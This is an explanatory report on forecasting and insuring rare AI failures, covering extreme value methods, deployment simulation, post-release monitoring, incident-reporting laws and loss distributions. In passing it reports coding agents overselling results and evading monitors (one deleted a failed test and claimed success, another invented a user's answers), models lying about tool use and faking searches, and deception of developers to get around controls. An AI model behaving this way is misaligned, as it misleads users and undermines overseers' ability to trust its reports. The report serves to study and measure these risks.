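A tester who runs 1,000 requests once each and sees them all pass can't tell which ones came closest to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each request will produce a bad output, then use the highest of these probabilities to forecast the maximum in a much larger set of requests.

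The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Just as averages of large samples tend towards a bell curve, the largest values tend, under fairly general conditions, towards one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, in which the share of cases above a threshold falls roughly exponentially as the threshold rises.

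They first convert each probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

If one request in n has a score of at least ψ, then for large n

log(1/n) ≈ a × ψ + b

This is a straight line, so they fit a and b to the ten highest test scores and extend the line. The forecast for the riskiest of n requests is

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a, which converts back to p = e^(−e^(−ψ))

Suppose the company wants to know how often its agent will pay an account number that the agent made up. In a test of 1,000 requests, the riskiest request has a one in 10,000 chance of causing this, and the tenth riskiest has a one in a million chance. Their scores are −2.22 and −2.63. For simplicity, we can draw a line through these two points instead of fitting all ten, which gives a = −5.68 and b = −19.52.

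| Number of requests | Failure probability of the riskiest request |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 |
| 10 million | 1 in 6 |

Adding up the probabilities along the whole line gives about 13 such payments a year. More than 90% of them would come from requests riskier than any in the test, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the line staying straight.

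Jones and colleagues checked the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 would be, and came within a factor of ten 72% of the time. When they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000, this rose to 86%. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some errors were very large.

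In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model. A harmful answer can have many wordings, so in a smaller experiment they also sampled 100 to 500 answers to each request. In three cases out of four, they correctly forecast whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. The payments agent would need something closer to this second approach, because it can reach a wrong payment in many ways. Estimating very small probabilities by counting harmful answers is slow, so Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling to speed this up.

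The largest deployment in the experiments was about 1,000 times the size of the test. The payments company would be extrapolating from 1,000 requests to 10 million, a factor of 10,000, which is ten times larger than the experiments covered.

### Why the forecast can be too high or too low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analysed where the errors come from. Chance tends to make the forecast too high, because the method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event, when on a logarithmic scale it is on average rarer than that. The method therefore overestimates how often such scores occur, and the error grows as the line extends.

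The forecast is too high if the highest scores, which form the tail, rise more slowly than a straight line, and too low if they rise faster.

For catastrophic risk, the most worrying error occurs when real use includes a rare, risky kind of request that the test lacks. The line then describes only the other requests, and the forecast can be far too low. Schwarzer and Niekum found underestimates of this sort with real toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried.

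Model B's $50 million error has the same structure. A random test of 1,000 requests has a one in 10,000 chance of including the two faults that trigger it. If the agent handled all other requests safely, the line would stay near zero, even though the agent fails every time both faults occur.

No forecasting formula can fix this if common requests carry no information about rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, use the test set to forecast the highest risk scores in the deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. These adjustments can make a model more predictable by making it more dangerous. In one run without safeguards, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking a secret rose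 from about 11% to more than 50%. To prevent this, in their main method they block any part of an adjustment that would raise a risk score.

Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments were small. In one, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters had to keep a password secret, and they used 44 prompts to forecast the results of 891. Training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much less likely. In the other, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. The error fell by a factor of 14, but ordinary training for better performance did just as well. Both forecasts covered a deployment only about 20 times the size of the test, and the largest model trained had 8 billion parameters.

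The first attempts at training on the toxic WildChat prompts left the models unable to reply properly. A gentler version avoided this but reduced the squared error only by a factor of about three. Training also requires risk scores for a deployment-sized set of inputs, so it makes most sense for a developer who will need many forecasts from small tests.

### Replaying real conversations

A test set drawn from real use is less likely to lack an important kind of request. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) introduced a method called Deployment Simulation. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, removes identifying information, and deletes the old model's last reply. The new model then writes its own reply, and a judge model checks it for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as lying about using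 a tool. The share of replies with each behaviour is the forecast of its rate after release.

OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series. The median forecast error was a factor of 1.5, so for a behaviour with a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7 in 100,000. The largest errors were roughly ten times larger. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

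Three of the four models were already in use when OpenAI made its estimates. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers registered their first forecasts for the fourth, GPT-5.4, on March 6, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results, so they could not have fitted these forecasts to the outcome.

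The table shows five of the 20 behaviours, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

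The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple. But it underestimated calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something, by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method.

They also compared the simulation with the assumption that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but not on average. It did better on behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was more accurate for 8 of 11. Those behaviours are the most important to forecast, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which they will be.

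### Errors from the simulation and from changes in use

To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own period of use. The users were the same, so any remaining difference from its real replies had to come from the simulation. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main problem was that the software generating the replies differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed this.

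Changes in what users ask caused smaller errors, but this result may not last, because none of the four releases brought a sudden large change in what the models could do. If a new model can make payments for the first time, old conversations will contain few requests for payments. World events, new tools and seasons can also change what users ask for. OpenAI suggests using the most recent conversations, since the rates of many behaviours varied considerably while a single model was in use.

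The simulation is also limited to one reply, so it cannot show how a customer would react to a wrong answer, or how a small mistake might grow over the next 20 steps. Simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments with ChatGPT, but it may improve them for an agent that handles payments.

Replay has a clear advantage over most artificial tests because models take replayed conversations for tests about as often as they do real ones. It does not help much with very rare failures, since a simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure as rare as Model B's worst error. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the imbalance, as in importance sampling.

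The same applies to failures nobody has thought of. OpenAI uses an automated audit to search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. The audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show this behaviour. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. Williams and colleagues calculate that, if the audit never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times, this rules out new behaviours more common than about one in 35,000. A failure just below that rate would still occur nearly 300 times in 10 million requests.

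Outside auditors can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed conversations from the public WildChat dataset in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* Their estimates were within a factor of about three of the real rates on average. But the errors were about 37 times larger for six agent-related behaviours than for the others. WildChat is a poor guide to how an agent will behave because it dates from 2023 and 2024 and consists mostly of short chats.

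### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent's replies include actions, which makes them harder to replay. The company can't let an untested model release real payments, and it can't restore its bank's computers to their earlier state. OpenAI addresses this by having a second model simulate the tools' responses.

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions of OpenAI employees. They gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to say which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of this help, and 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing, when the model had all of it.

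The digital bank Nubank also uses simulated tools to screen its customer-service agents. According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a batch of 100 simulated conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the screening has caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. Tools that would change something return artificial responses in the correct format, so the simulation does not test the systems behind the tools, including their delays and side effects.

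This gap is serious for the payments agent because, if the simulated bank always confirms each batch, Model B's worst error will never occur, however many requests the company replays. A simulator that copies failures from the original sessions is better, but the company should still inject the faults it knows about.

### Watching for rare failures after release

A company can easily check a forecast of a common behaviour, as OpenAI did by applying the same judge to GPT-5.4's real replies and comparing the rates. A catastrophe forecast is much harder to check because the company may see no catastrophes for years. Suppose it forecasts one catastrophe in 100 years, but the true rate is one in ten years. There is still a 90% chance that the first year will pass without one, and a 37% chance that the first ten years will.

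Reviewing a random sample of logs doesn't solve this problem. If employees check 100,000 of the year's 10 million requests, they have a 1% chance of seeing any particular failure. They can learn more by also checking every request with a known risk factor, such as a missing confirmation from the bank. About 10,000 requests a year lack that confirmation, few enough to review in full. They still need the random sample, because it is the only way to find failures with other causes.

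Near misses, in which something goes wrong but does no harm, provide more data than catastrophes do. With the block on batches above $1 million, each wrong batch that an employee rejects is a near miss, and the expected number with Model B is one a year. The rate of catastrophes is then

wrong batches per year × share that employees wrongly approve

If employees approve one wrong batch in 100, the rate is 0.01 a year, which is the company's limit. The company could test the employees by planting fake wrong batches. They would have to reject about 300 in a row to show that they approve no more than 1%. The company can test the forecast by counting the real near misses. If the forecast is right and failures are independent, the chance of three wrong batches in the first month is about one in 11,000. Three would mean that the forecast is almost certainly wrong, or that the failures share a cause.

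The company could get an even earlier warning if it can estimate failure probabilities for real requests. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest probability seen so far and refitting the line as new requests arrive. The company could then forecast how much longer it can run the model at an acceptable risk. Refitting also makes the forecast less vulnerable to changes in what customers ask.

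Every model update requires new estimates, because an old rate can be too low or too high for the new model. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate of replies that supported extremism rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000, while the rate of help with violent wrongdoing fell by more than a third. After updating the model or changing the agent's instructions or tools, the company should replay recent requests through the new version, repeat the fault tests and start a new count of near misses. If it also changes the judge, it has to run the new judge on the old model's outputs, or it won't know whether the model or the judge caused a difference.

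### What 8,600 coding sessions showed

Outside researchers can also measure failures in real use if they have access to logs. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the AI research organisation Transluce, examined about 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for real work. It looked for "overselling", which means giving the user a false impression of success, and "monitor evasion", which means weakening checks or reviews without permission. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and reported that it had converted the tests.

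| Source of sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat, a public dataset | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own work | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The headline figure of about 2% for each behaviour applies only to the public dataset. The two sources differ in their users and tasks, and perhaps in how closely people supervised the agents, so neither rate is a good forecast for another company. Even if the judge found no severe monitor evasion in Transluce's 3,671 sessions, the true rate could be as high as one in 1,200.

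A session counted as severe if the agent's behaviour was flagrant or if it had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code straight to a live product. A severe session therefore did not always cause large losses. In one of Transluce's examples, an agent invented a user's answers to 16 questions and saved them as the user's decisions. This was severe because it was flagrant, although the user noticed and the agent's work was reversed. An assessor who wants to estimate losses would need to separate flagrant behaviour from serious consequences.

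The judge was Claude Opus 5, working from detailed written rules. Transluce refined the rules by checking flagged cases by hand and having a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue against each severe finding. This reduces false alarms, but it does little to find severe cases that the judge missed. Some severe cases may also be impossible to detect from the logs, since a judge can't check an agent's claim against evidence that nobody recorded.

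### What incident reports collect and miss

One company will rarely see enough catastrophes to estimate their rate, so combining reports from many companies would help. Current US state laws do little to make this possible.

California requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. According to the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm: a catastrophe as the law defines it, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but it counts only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

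Starting in January 2027, New York's law will allow only 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In both states, a developer must tell the appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that developers in New York can amend a report when they learn more.

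California's official reporting form must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. New York's form has the same four items, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. Neither law requires the form to include the number of uses, so a regulator with three reports cannot tell whether the model failed three times in a million uses or in a billion. The forms also need not include the model's version, what triggered the failure, the size of the loss, or how someone discovered the failure.

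Most near misses fall outside the laws' definitions. The UK cyber incident of July 2026 would probably not have qualified under either law, because AISI found no evidence of harm and the target of the deception was a software maintainer rather than the model's developer. The payments company would not have to report its $50 million error either, because it only uses a frontier model and the loss is far below the legal threshold for a catastrophe.

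Secrecy also limits what others can learn from the reports, which California exempts from its public records law. From January 2027, the state will publish an annual summary, but only with anonymised and combined information. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and may make developers more willing to report, but a company that uses the same model might never learn about a failure it could have prevented.

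In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that New York's law has deeper gaps. It covers models based mainly on the resources used to train them, although an agent's risk also depends on its tools, its autonomy and where people use it. When anyone can download a model, its developer often cannot see what happens to it. They therefore want reports from the whole chain of companies that supply and use a model. They also call for common standards for describing incidents and cheaper ways to report them, because the law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

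## How much harm a failure does, and who can bear it

A regulator who knew exactly how often an agent failed would still need to know how much harm the failures do. Severity is often harder to estimate than frequency, because the most harmful failures have the fewest examples. Severity also determines who can cover the loss. A company can absorb a $10 error but may need an insurer for a $50 million one, and some losses are too large for any insurer.

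### Fewer failures per use, more harm in total

Expected harm is exposure times failure rate times average severity, so it can grow while the failure rate falls. Suppose Model B's developer cuts the $10 errors from 0.5% of requests to 0.1% but leaves the rate of the $50 million error unchanged, and the payments company responds by doubling its traffic to 20 million requests a year. The overall failure rate falls by 80%, but the expected annual loss rises from $50.5 million to $100.2 million because the company now expects two catastrophic failures a year instead of one.

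Public data show a rough version of this pattern. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report that an index of incidents involving frontier models doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while an index of usage grew about 4.5-fold each year. Incidents per use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years, but the number of incidents quadrupled. Both indices combine very different things, and Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy, and the period too short, for strong conclusions. They also have a commercial interest, since Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, and several co-authors work for insurers and brokers.

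Some argue that the worst AI incidents are becoming more harmful. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025, a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over false statements in AI search results, which it blamed for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. But a few well-known cases are weak evidence of a trend. The largest loss on record would tend to rise even if the typical incident had not changed, because more incidents mean more chances of an extreme one.

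*Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk* (Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke, 2026) gives a better reason to expect the divergence. Evaluations and training mostly target common failures that do little harm. Developers can make those failures rarer, and report the improvement accurately, while severe incidents continue or get worse.

### The Pareto distribution

The usual model for heavy-tailed losses is the Pareto distribution. If m is the smallest loss and a is a number called the tail index, the chance that a loss exceeds x is

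P(L > x) = (m / x)^a, for x of at least m

A lower index means a heavier tail. At an index of 1.2, a loss ten times as large is only about 16 times as rare. Two further formulas follow, both for an index above 1:

average loss = a × m / (a − 1)

share of the expected total carried by the worst share q of losses = q^(1 − 1/a)

With a tail index of 1.2, the worst 1% of losses account for 0.01^(1/6), or about 46%, of the expected total. At an index of 1 or less, the average loss is infinite, because a tenfold increase in size makes a loss at most ten times rarer. Losses between $1,000 and $10,000 therefore add at least as much to the average as losses between $100 and $1,000, and each further tenfold range adds at least as much as the one before it.

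This changes the annual estimate even for Model B's 50,000 small errors a year, leaving aside its $50 million failure. If the errors cost at least $10 each and their costs follow a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.2, half of them cost less than $18, but the average is $60. The expected annual loss is then $3 million, not the $500,000 the company would calculate if it assumed $10 for every error.

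The company could try to estimate the average cost of an error from its records. But a sample of 1,000 errors has a 37% chance of including none of the costliest 0.1%, which account for about a third of the expected total cost. If it includes none, the sample average would typically be about $41.

Estimating the index instead is imprecise. The standard error is roughly a/√n, so 100 recorded errors would give a 95% range of about 0.96 to 1.44 for the index. The expected annual loss is about $1.6 million at the top of that range and infinite at the bottom. With 1,000 errors, the expected annual loss would be between $2.3 million and $4.5 million, provided that losses larger than any on record follow the same curve.

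No company can lose an infinite amount, because something always limits the loss, even if it is only the account balance. The table shows the expected annual loss from the 50,000 errors under different limits.

| Tail index | No error can cost more than $1 million | No error can cost more than $50 million | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| 1.2 | $2.8 million | $2.9 million | $3.0 million |
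| 1.0 | $6.3 million | $8.2 million | Infinite |
| 0.9 | $11.3 million | $18.9 million | Infinite |

The limit makes almost no difference at an index of 1.5 but largely determines the answer at 0.9. This is another argument for the block on batches above $1 million, because it protects the company most when its loss records are least informative.

### The cost of coding agents' mistakes

Apollo Research has published some of the few figures on how the cost of agents' mistakes is distributed. Across 25,400 of its coding-agent sessions, the costliest 10% accounted for 57% of the estimated cost, and the costliest 1% accounted for 20%.

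A Pareto distribution and a cutoff Pareto, which starts out much the same but falls faster at large sizes, fit these costs best. An exponential distribution, whose tail is lighter still, fit much worse. The choice between the two Pareto distributions matters a great deal for a larger deployment. With 10,000 times as many sessions, or about 254 million, the costliest session would typically cost about $10,000 under the cutoff Pareto and about $760,000 under the ordinary one.

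The published shares slightly favour a cutoff. In a pure Pareto distribution, a 57% share for the top tenth would imply an index of about 1.3, while a 20% share for the top hundredth would imply about 1.5, so the extreme end looks lighter than the rest. But samples also tend to miss the very largest losses, which would explain some of this difference. The evidence is too weak to rely on, so it is prudent for an assessor to plan with both figures until more sessions favour one of them. The costs are also estimates from a single organisation's coding work, and losses from agents that can move money may have a quite different tail.

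Public complaints include more severe cases but don't show how often failures occur. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) graded 547 incidents that users of coding agents had reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss software. Nearly 60% fell into the top two of five severity levels. About 31% involved lost data, and 48 incidents caused a direct financial loss. In one eight-hour session, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code and added 555 lines that did not work. People seldom report trivial mistakes, so these figures don't show that 60% of agents' failures are severe. The five-level scale also doesn't distinguish a top-level incident that cost a thousand dollars from one that cost a hundred million.

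### One fault, many companies

Insurers cope with large losses by pooling them, which works only if the losses do not all happen at once. In the first payments example, a software fault happens about once in ten years and makes Model B lose $500 million in a day. Suppose an insurer covers 20 companies that all use Model B.

Suppose 20 companies use the same AI model, and each has a 10% chance per year of a failure that costs $500 million. If the failures are independent, about two companies will have one in an average year, and an insurer with $2.5 billion could pay all the claims in almost 99% of years. If the failures instead come from a fault in the shared model, all 20 companies have one on the same day, on average once every ten years, and the claims total $10 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion a year in both cases, but in the second case the first failure would bankrupt the insurer.

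Pooling can fail when losses are heavy-tailed, even if they are independent. The largest of n Pareto losses with tail index a typically grows in proportion to n^(1/a), while premiums grow in proportion to n. If a is 0.9, an insurer that sells 1,000 times as many policies collects 1,000 times the premiums, but its largest claim is typically about 2,150 times as big.

The market for AI models is concentrated enough to make shared faults a serious concern. According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80% of business use of foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies build products on. Three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing services that agents run on. In 2025, OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because many users found the model sycophantic. That change did limited damage, but a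 subtle fault in how a model handles payments could spread just as quickly.

Many companies could be harmed at once even without a shared supplier. Malicious instructions hidden in a message could pass from one agent to the next, and a single court ruling could make thousands of companies liable for something they had all been doing. Agents from different companies could also react to each other in a loop, as trading programs have done in stock-market crashes.

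Each large provider runs several families of models, and most application developers keep a backup from another provider, which gives some protection. A backup helps when a model stops responding, but much less when the model pays the wrong account without any sign of error. The software then has no signal to switch, and the results from *Humanity's First Exam* suggest that the second model may make the same mistake. Trout and colleagues judge the risk of correlated losses to be low or manageable for now, and say that odd behaviour among groups of agents has not yet caused a catastrophic loss, but they expect this to change quickly.

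### What an insurer would charge

Trout and colleagues propose a schematic formula for the price of cover:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor) / (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss. The system factor reflects the agent's design and safeguards, the sector factor reflects where it is used, and the accumulation factor is a surcharge for losses that could hit many customers at once.

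Suppose the payments company's agent just meets its limit of one $50 million error per billion requests. At 10 million requests a year, the expected loss is $500,000. If the three factors together come to 1.5 and the profit margin is 10%, the premium is about $830,000.

However, the insurer has to believe the failure rate. If the only evidence is a test of a million requests with no failures, the rate could be as high as three in a million, and the same formula gives a price of $2.5 billion. No one would buy or sell at that price. An insurer would more likely refuse, or cover only a small part of the loss.

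Holding capital to pay claims adds to the cost of insurance. An insurer that covered this company alone would need about $50 million on hand for a claim it expects once a century. If investors want a 10% return on that money, it costs $5 million a year, ten times the expected loss. With 100 such companies failing independently, the insurer could hold enough for four claims and pay every claim in more than 99% of years. It would then need $2 million of capital per company, which costs $200,000 a year. Most of the saving disappears if the companies share a model that can fail for all of them at once.

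Trout and colleagues would fill in the formula without decades of claims by taking the probability from tests that imitate real use, the exposure from records of how much a customer uses the model, and the severity from past incidents and red teaming. They expect loss statistics to go out of date quickly because models change so fast. Their case for using current tests is reasonable for common failures, but they go too far in saying that red teaming bounds the upper end of severity. If a red team gets an agent to release $5 million, it has shown that losses can reach at least that much, but it hasn't ruled out a loss of $50 million. A hard limit on payments can rule out a loss that large if the limit works.

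*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) tries a more detailed approach, pricing agents from records of their individual actions. In its simulations, it gives each action in a session a risk score, blends the average score with the expected shortfall of the scores to get a single number R, and converts this into an estimated probability of failure:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(6R − 3))

If R runs from 0 to 1, the formula's lowest possible probability is about 5%, so it cannot represent a failure that occurs once in a million sessions. The paper's loss figures come from cyber and software incidents, and it presents them as a stress test, not as rates an insurer could charge.

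### Exclusions, limits and backstops

Most insurance against AI agents' mistakes is unintentional. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agent risk came from older policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers never priced this risk into those policies, and customers cannot be sure they are covered.

Many insurers are now excluding AI from their policies. Since January 2026, standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy forms for US insurers, has let them exclude generative AI from general liability cover. US regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusions insurers have filed. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) calls for the government to help build a market for AI cover instead.

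Some specialist insurers do sell explicit cover, with limits of up to $50 million. For the payments company, the highest limit would be just enough to cover one of Model B's worst errors, but two clauses could decide whether the insurer pays.

An insurance payout can depend on how an event is defined. If ten wrong batches go out during the same software fault, and the policy pays up to $50 million per event, the company might receive $50 million or $500 million depending on whether a court counts one event or ten. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the two towers was one event or two.

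The other is an exclusion for faults in the underlying model, which Trout and colleagues recommend because those faults affect many customers at once. This makes sense for the insurer, but it may leave the company without cover for the risk it wanted to insure, since Model B's confusion between batches could well originate in the model. The two sides would also have to establish the cause of a failure, which would require detailed logs and perhaps running the same prompt on the model without the company's software.

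A company should therefore expect to bear much of a large loss itself, even if it is insured. In cyber insurance, a much older market, policies cover only 28% of an insured business's losses in the average breach.

Individual policies have limits, and so does the amount the insurance industry as a whole can pay. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could survive a catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars, such as a long failure at a major provider. They expect almost no private insurance for losses above $50 billion, such as those from an AI-assisted biological attack. For these losses they suggest a mutual fund among AI developers, bonds whose investors lose money if a catastrophe occurs, and government backstops, in which the state pays losses above a set amount.

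When insurers withdrew terrorism cover after September 11, building projects stalled and airlines could not fly until governments provided a backstop. A backstop moves the loss to taxpayers without reducing it. An AI developer who knows that someone else will pay also has less reason to prevent the loss, unless the cover comes with a price or conditions.

Insurers can also help reduce severe harm. In the United States, malpractice insurers and anaesthetists began to pool their claims and study the causes, and insurers then rewarded safer practice with premiums 15% to 25% lower. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%. Other medical advances probably contributed. Current incident reports on AI do not provide a shared record like these pooled claims.

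### Pricing events that have never happened

There are no insurance claims to study for the largest losses. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An estimate based only on past losses leaves out the last two groups. The paper's method is meant to help people imagine more of the third group. One team writes detailed scenarios, including the causes and what might limit the damage. A separate team of insurance underwriters estimates how often each scenario would occur and what it would cost. Decision-makers then combine the results, and the teams repeat the process.

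The simplest version of the calculation adds up the losses over a period t:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the random number of catastrophes and each Z is the size of one catastrophe. The exponential distribution is the easiest to assume for the sizes, but it fitted Apollo's data badly, so the choice of distribution needs as much scrutiny here as it does for small errors.

Suppose the payments company's writers begin with two scenarios. In the first, a single wrong batch costs $50 million and happens once in 100 years. In the second, a fault that sends ten wrong batches costs $500 million and happens once in 1,000 years. Each adds $500,000 to the expected annual loss, for a total of $1 million. Then someone thinks of a way for a criminal to use the agent to drain $2 billion from customers' accounts. If the underwriters estimate that this would happen once in 1,000 years, the total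 triples to $3 million. If they estimate once in 100 years, the total is $21 million.

That sensitivity is the main objection to the method. Nobody has observed the $2 billion theft, so its probability is a guess, and the guess determines the answer. A precise-looking total can hide the guesswork. For example, Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that poor insurance could cost the United States some $200 billion of GDP over a decade. The estimate comes from an assumed change of 0.08 in a national score for AI readiness, which Trout's company scaled up in proportion.

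Carpenter (2026) argues in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government should ask insurers to estimate the losses from the most severe AI risks, as it already does for terrorism. A 2024 government questionnaire described a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning, with 100 pounds of TNT and a stated amount of radioactive caesium. It specified the wind and the area of contamination, and asked insurers for the cost of damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

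The precedent is good but covers only half of the problem, because the Atlanta question assumes the bomb goes off and insurers have to estimate only its cost, not its probability. They also have lists of the buildings and workers they insure near that corner. For AI, according to Trout and colleagues, nobody systematically tracks how many agents depend on the same models, tools and data, so even the cost of a specified failure would be hard to work out.

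Nuclear power also provides some evidence that insurers can estimate the probability of rare accidents. Early insurers put the chance of a serious accident at about one in 400 for each year a reactor operates, and a later study found this to be roughly right. The estimate in a government report at the time was one in 20,000. One success does not show that underwriters can do the same for AI, especially since nuclear insurers could send engineers who understood a reactor's parts to inspect it.

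An assessor can show how uncertain an estimate is by asking several underwriters to price the same scenario separately and reporting the full range of their answers. Some decisions do not require a probability. If the payments company has $200 million in reserve, it could survive one wrong batch of $50 million but not ten in a day. It can require a second approval or buy more insurance without first agreeing on whether such a day comes once in a century or once in a thousand years.

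## How banks and their supervisors assess tail risk

Regulators help set how large a loss a bank must be able to survive by requiring it to hold enough capital, which is money from its owners that absorbs losses. They let some large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital their trading requires. These models estimate tail losses, but the estimates can be wrong. If a model predicts that losses will exceed $10 million on 1% of days but they actually do so on 2%, the bank may unknowingly hold too little capital.

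Bank supervisors use the term "model risk" for the danger that a model misleads its users. The risk arises with trading models and with others, such as one that estimates how much a bank owes a merchant. Supervisors set numerical rules for measuring trading losses but give banks much more freedom in assessing model risk.

### From value at risk to expected shortfall

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards that countries write into their own rules. From 1996, its standard for trading losses relied on 99% value at risk. Revised standards in 2016 and 2019 switched to 97.5% expected shortfall, though countries have been slow to implement them.

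The two figures are almost the same if losses follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ:

99% value at risk ≈ 2.33σ

97.5% expected shortfall ≈ 2.34σ

Expected shortfall at the 97.5% level and value at risk at the 99% level differ when losses are heavy-tailed. For a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 3, expected shortfall is about 11% higher, and with an index of 1.2, which means a heavier tail, it is 2.8 times as high. Other things being equal, switching from value at risk to expected shortfall therefore raises capital requirements most for portfolios that could suffer very large, rare losses. Banks must also base expected shortfall on a past period of severe market stress, so that a few calm years don't make the risk look small.

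A year has about 250 trading days, so the worst 2.5% are about six days a year, which is far more frequent than a once-in-a-century loss. If the payments company applied Basel's 2.5% to individual requests, Model B's expected shortfall would be $202, compared with $505 for the worst 1%, because the same rare loss would be averaged over more requests.

Stress tests can cover worse outcomes because they don't need a probability. A supervisor describes a severe recession or market crash and checks whether the bank would still have enough capital after its estimated losses. The US Federal Reserve's scenario for 2025 had unemployment rising to 10% and house prices falling by a third. In a reverse stress test, the bank starts from its own failure and looks for events that could cause it. The payments company did a simple stress test when it worked out that $200 million in reserve would cover one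 wrong batch but not ten.

A stress test is only as severe as the scenario chosen for it. The loss estimates also come from models, and the data used to build those models may not include conditions as bad as those in the scenario.

### What 250 trading days can show

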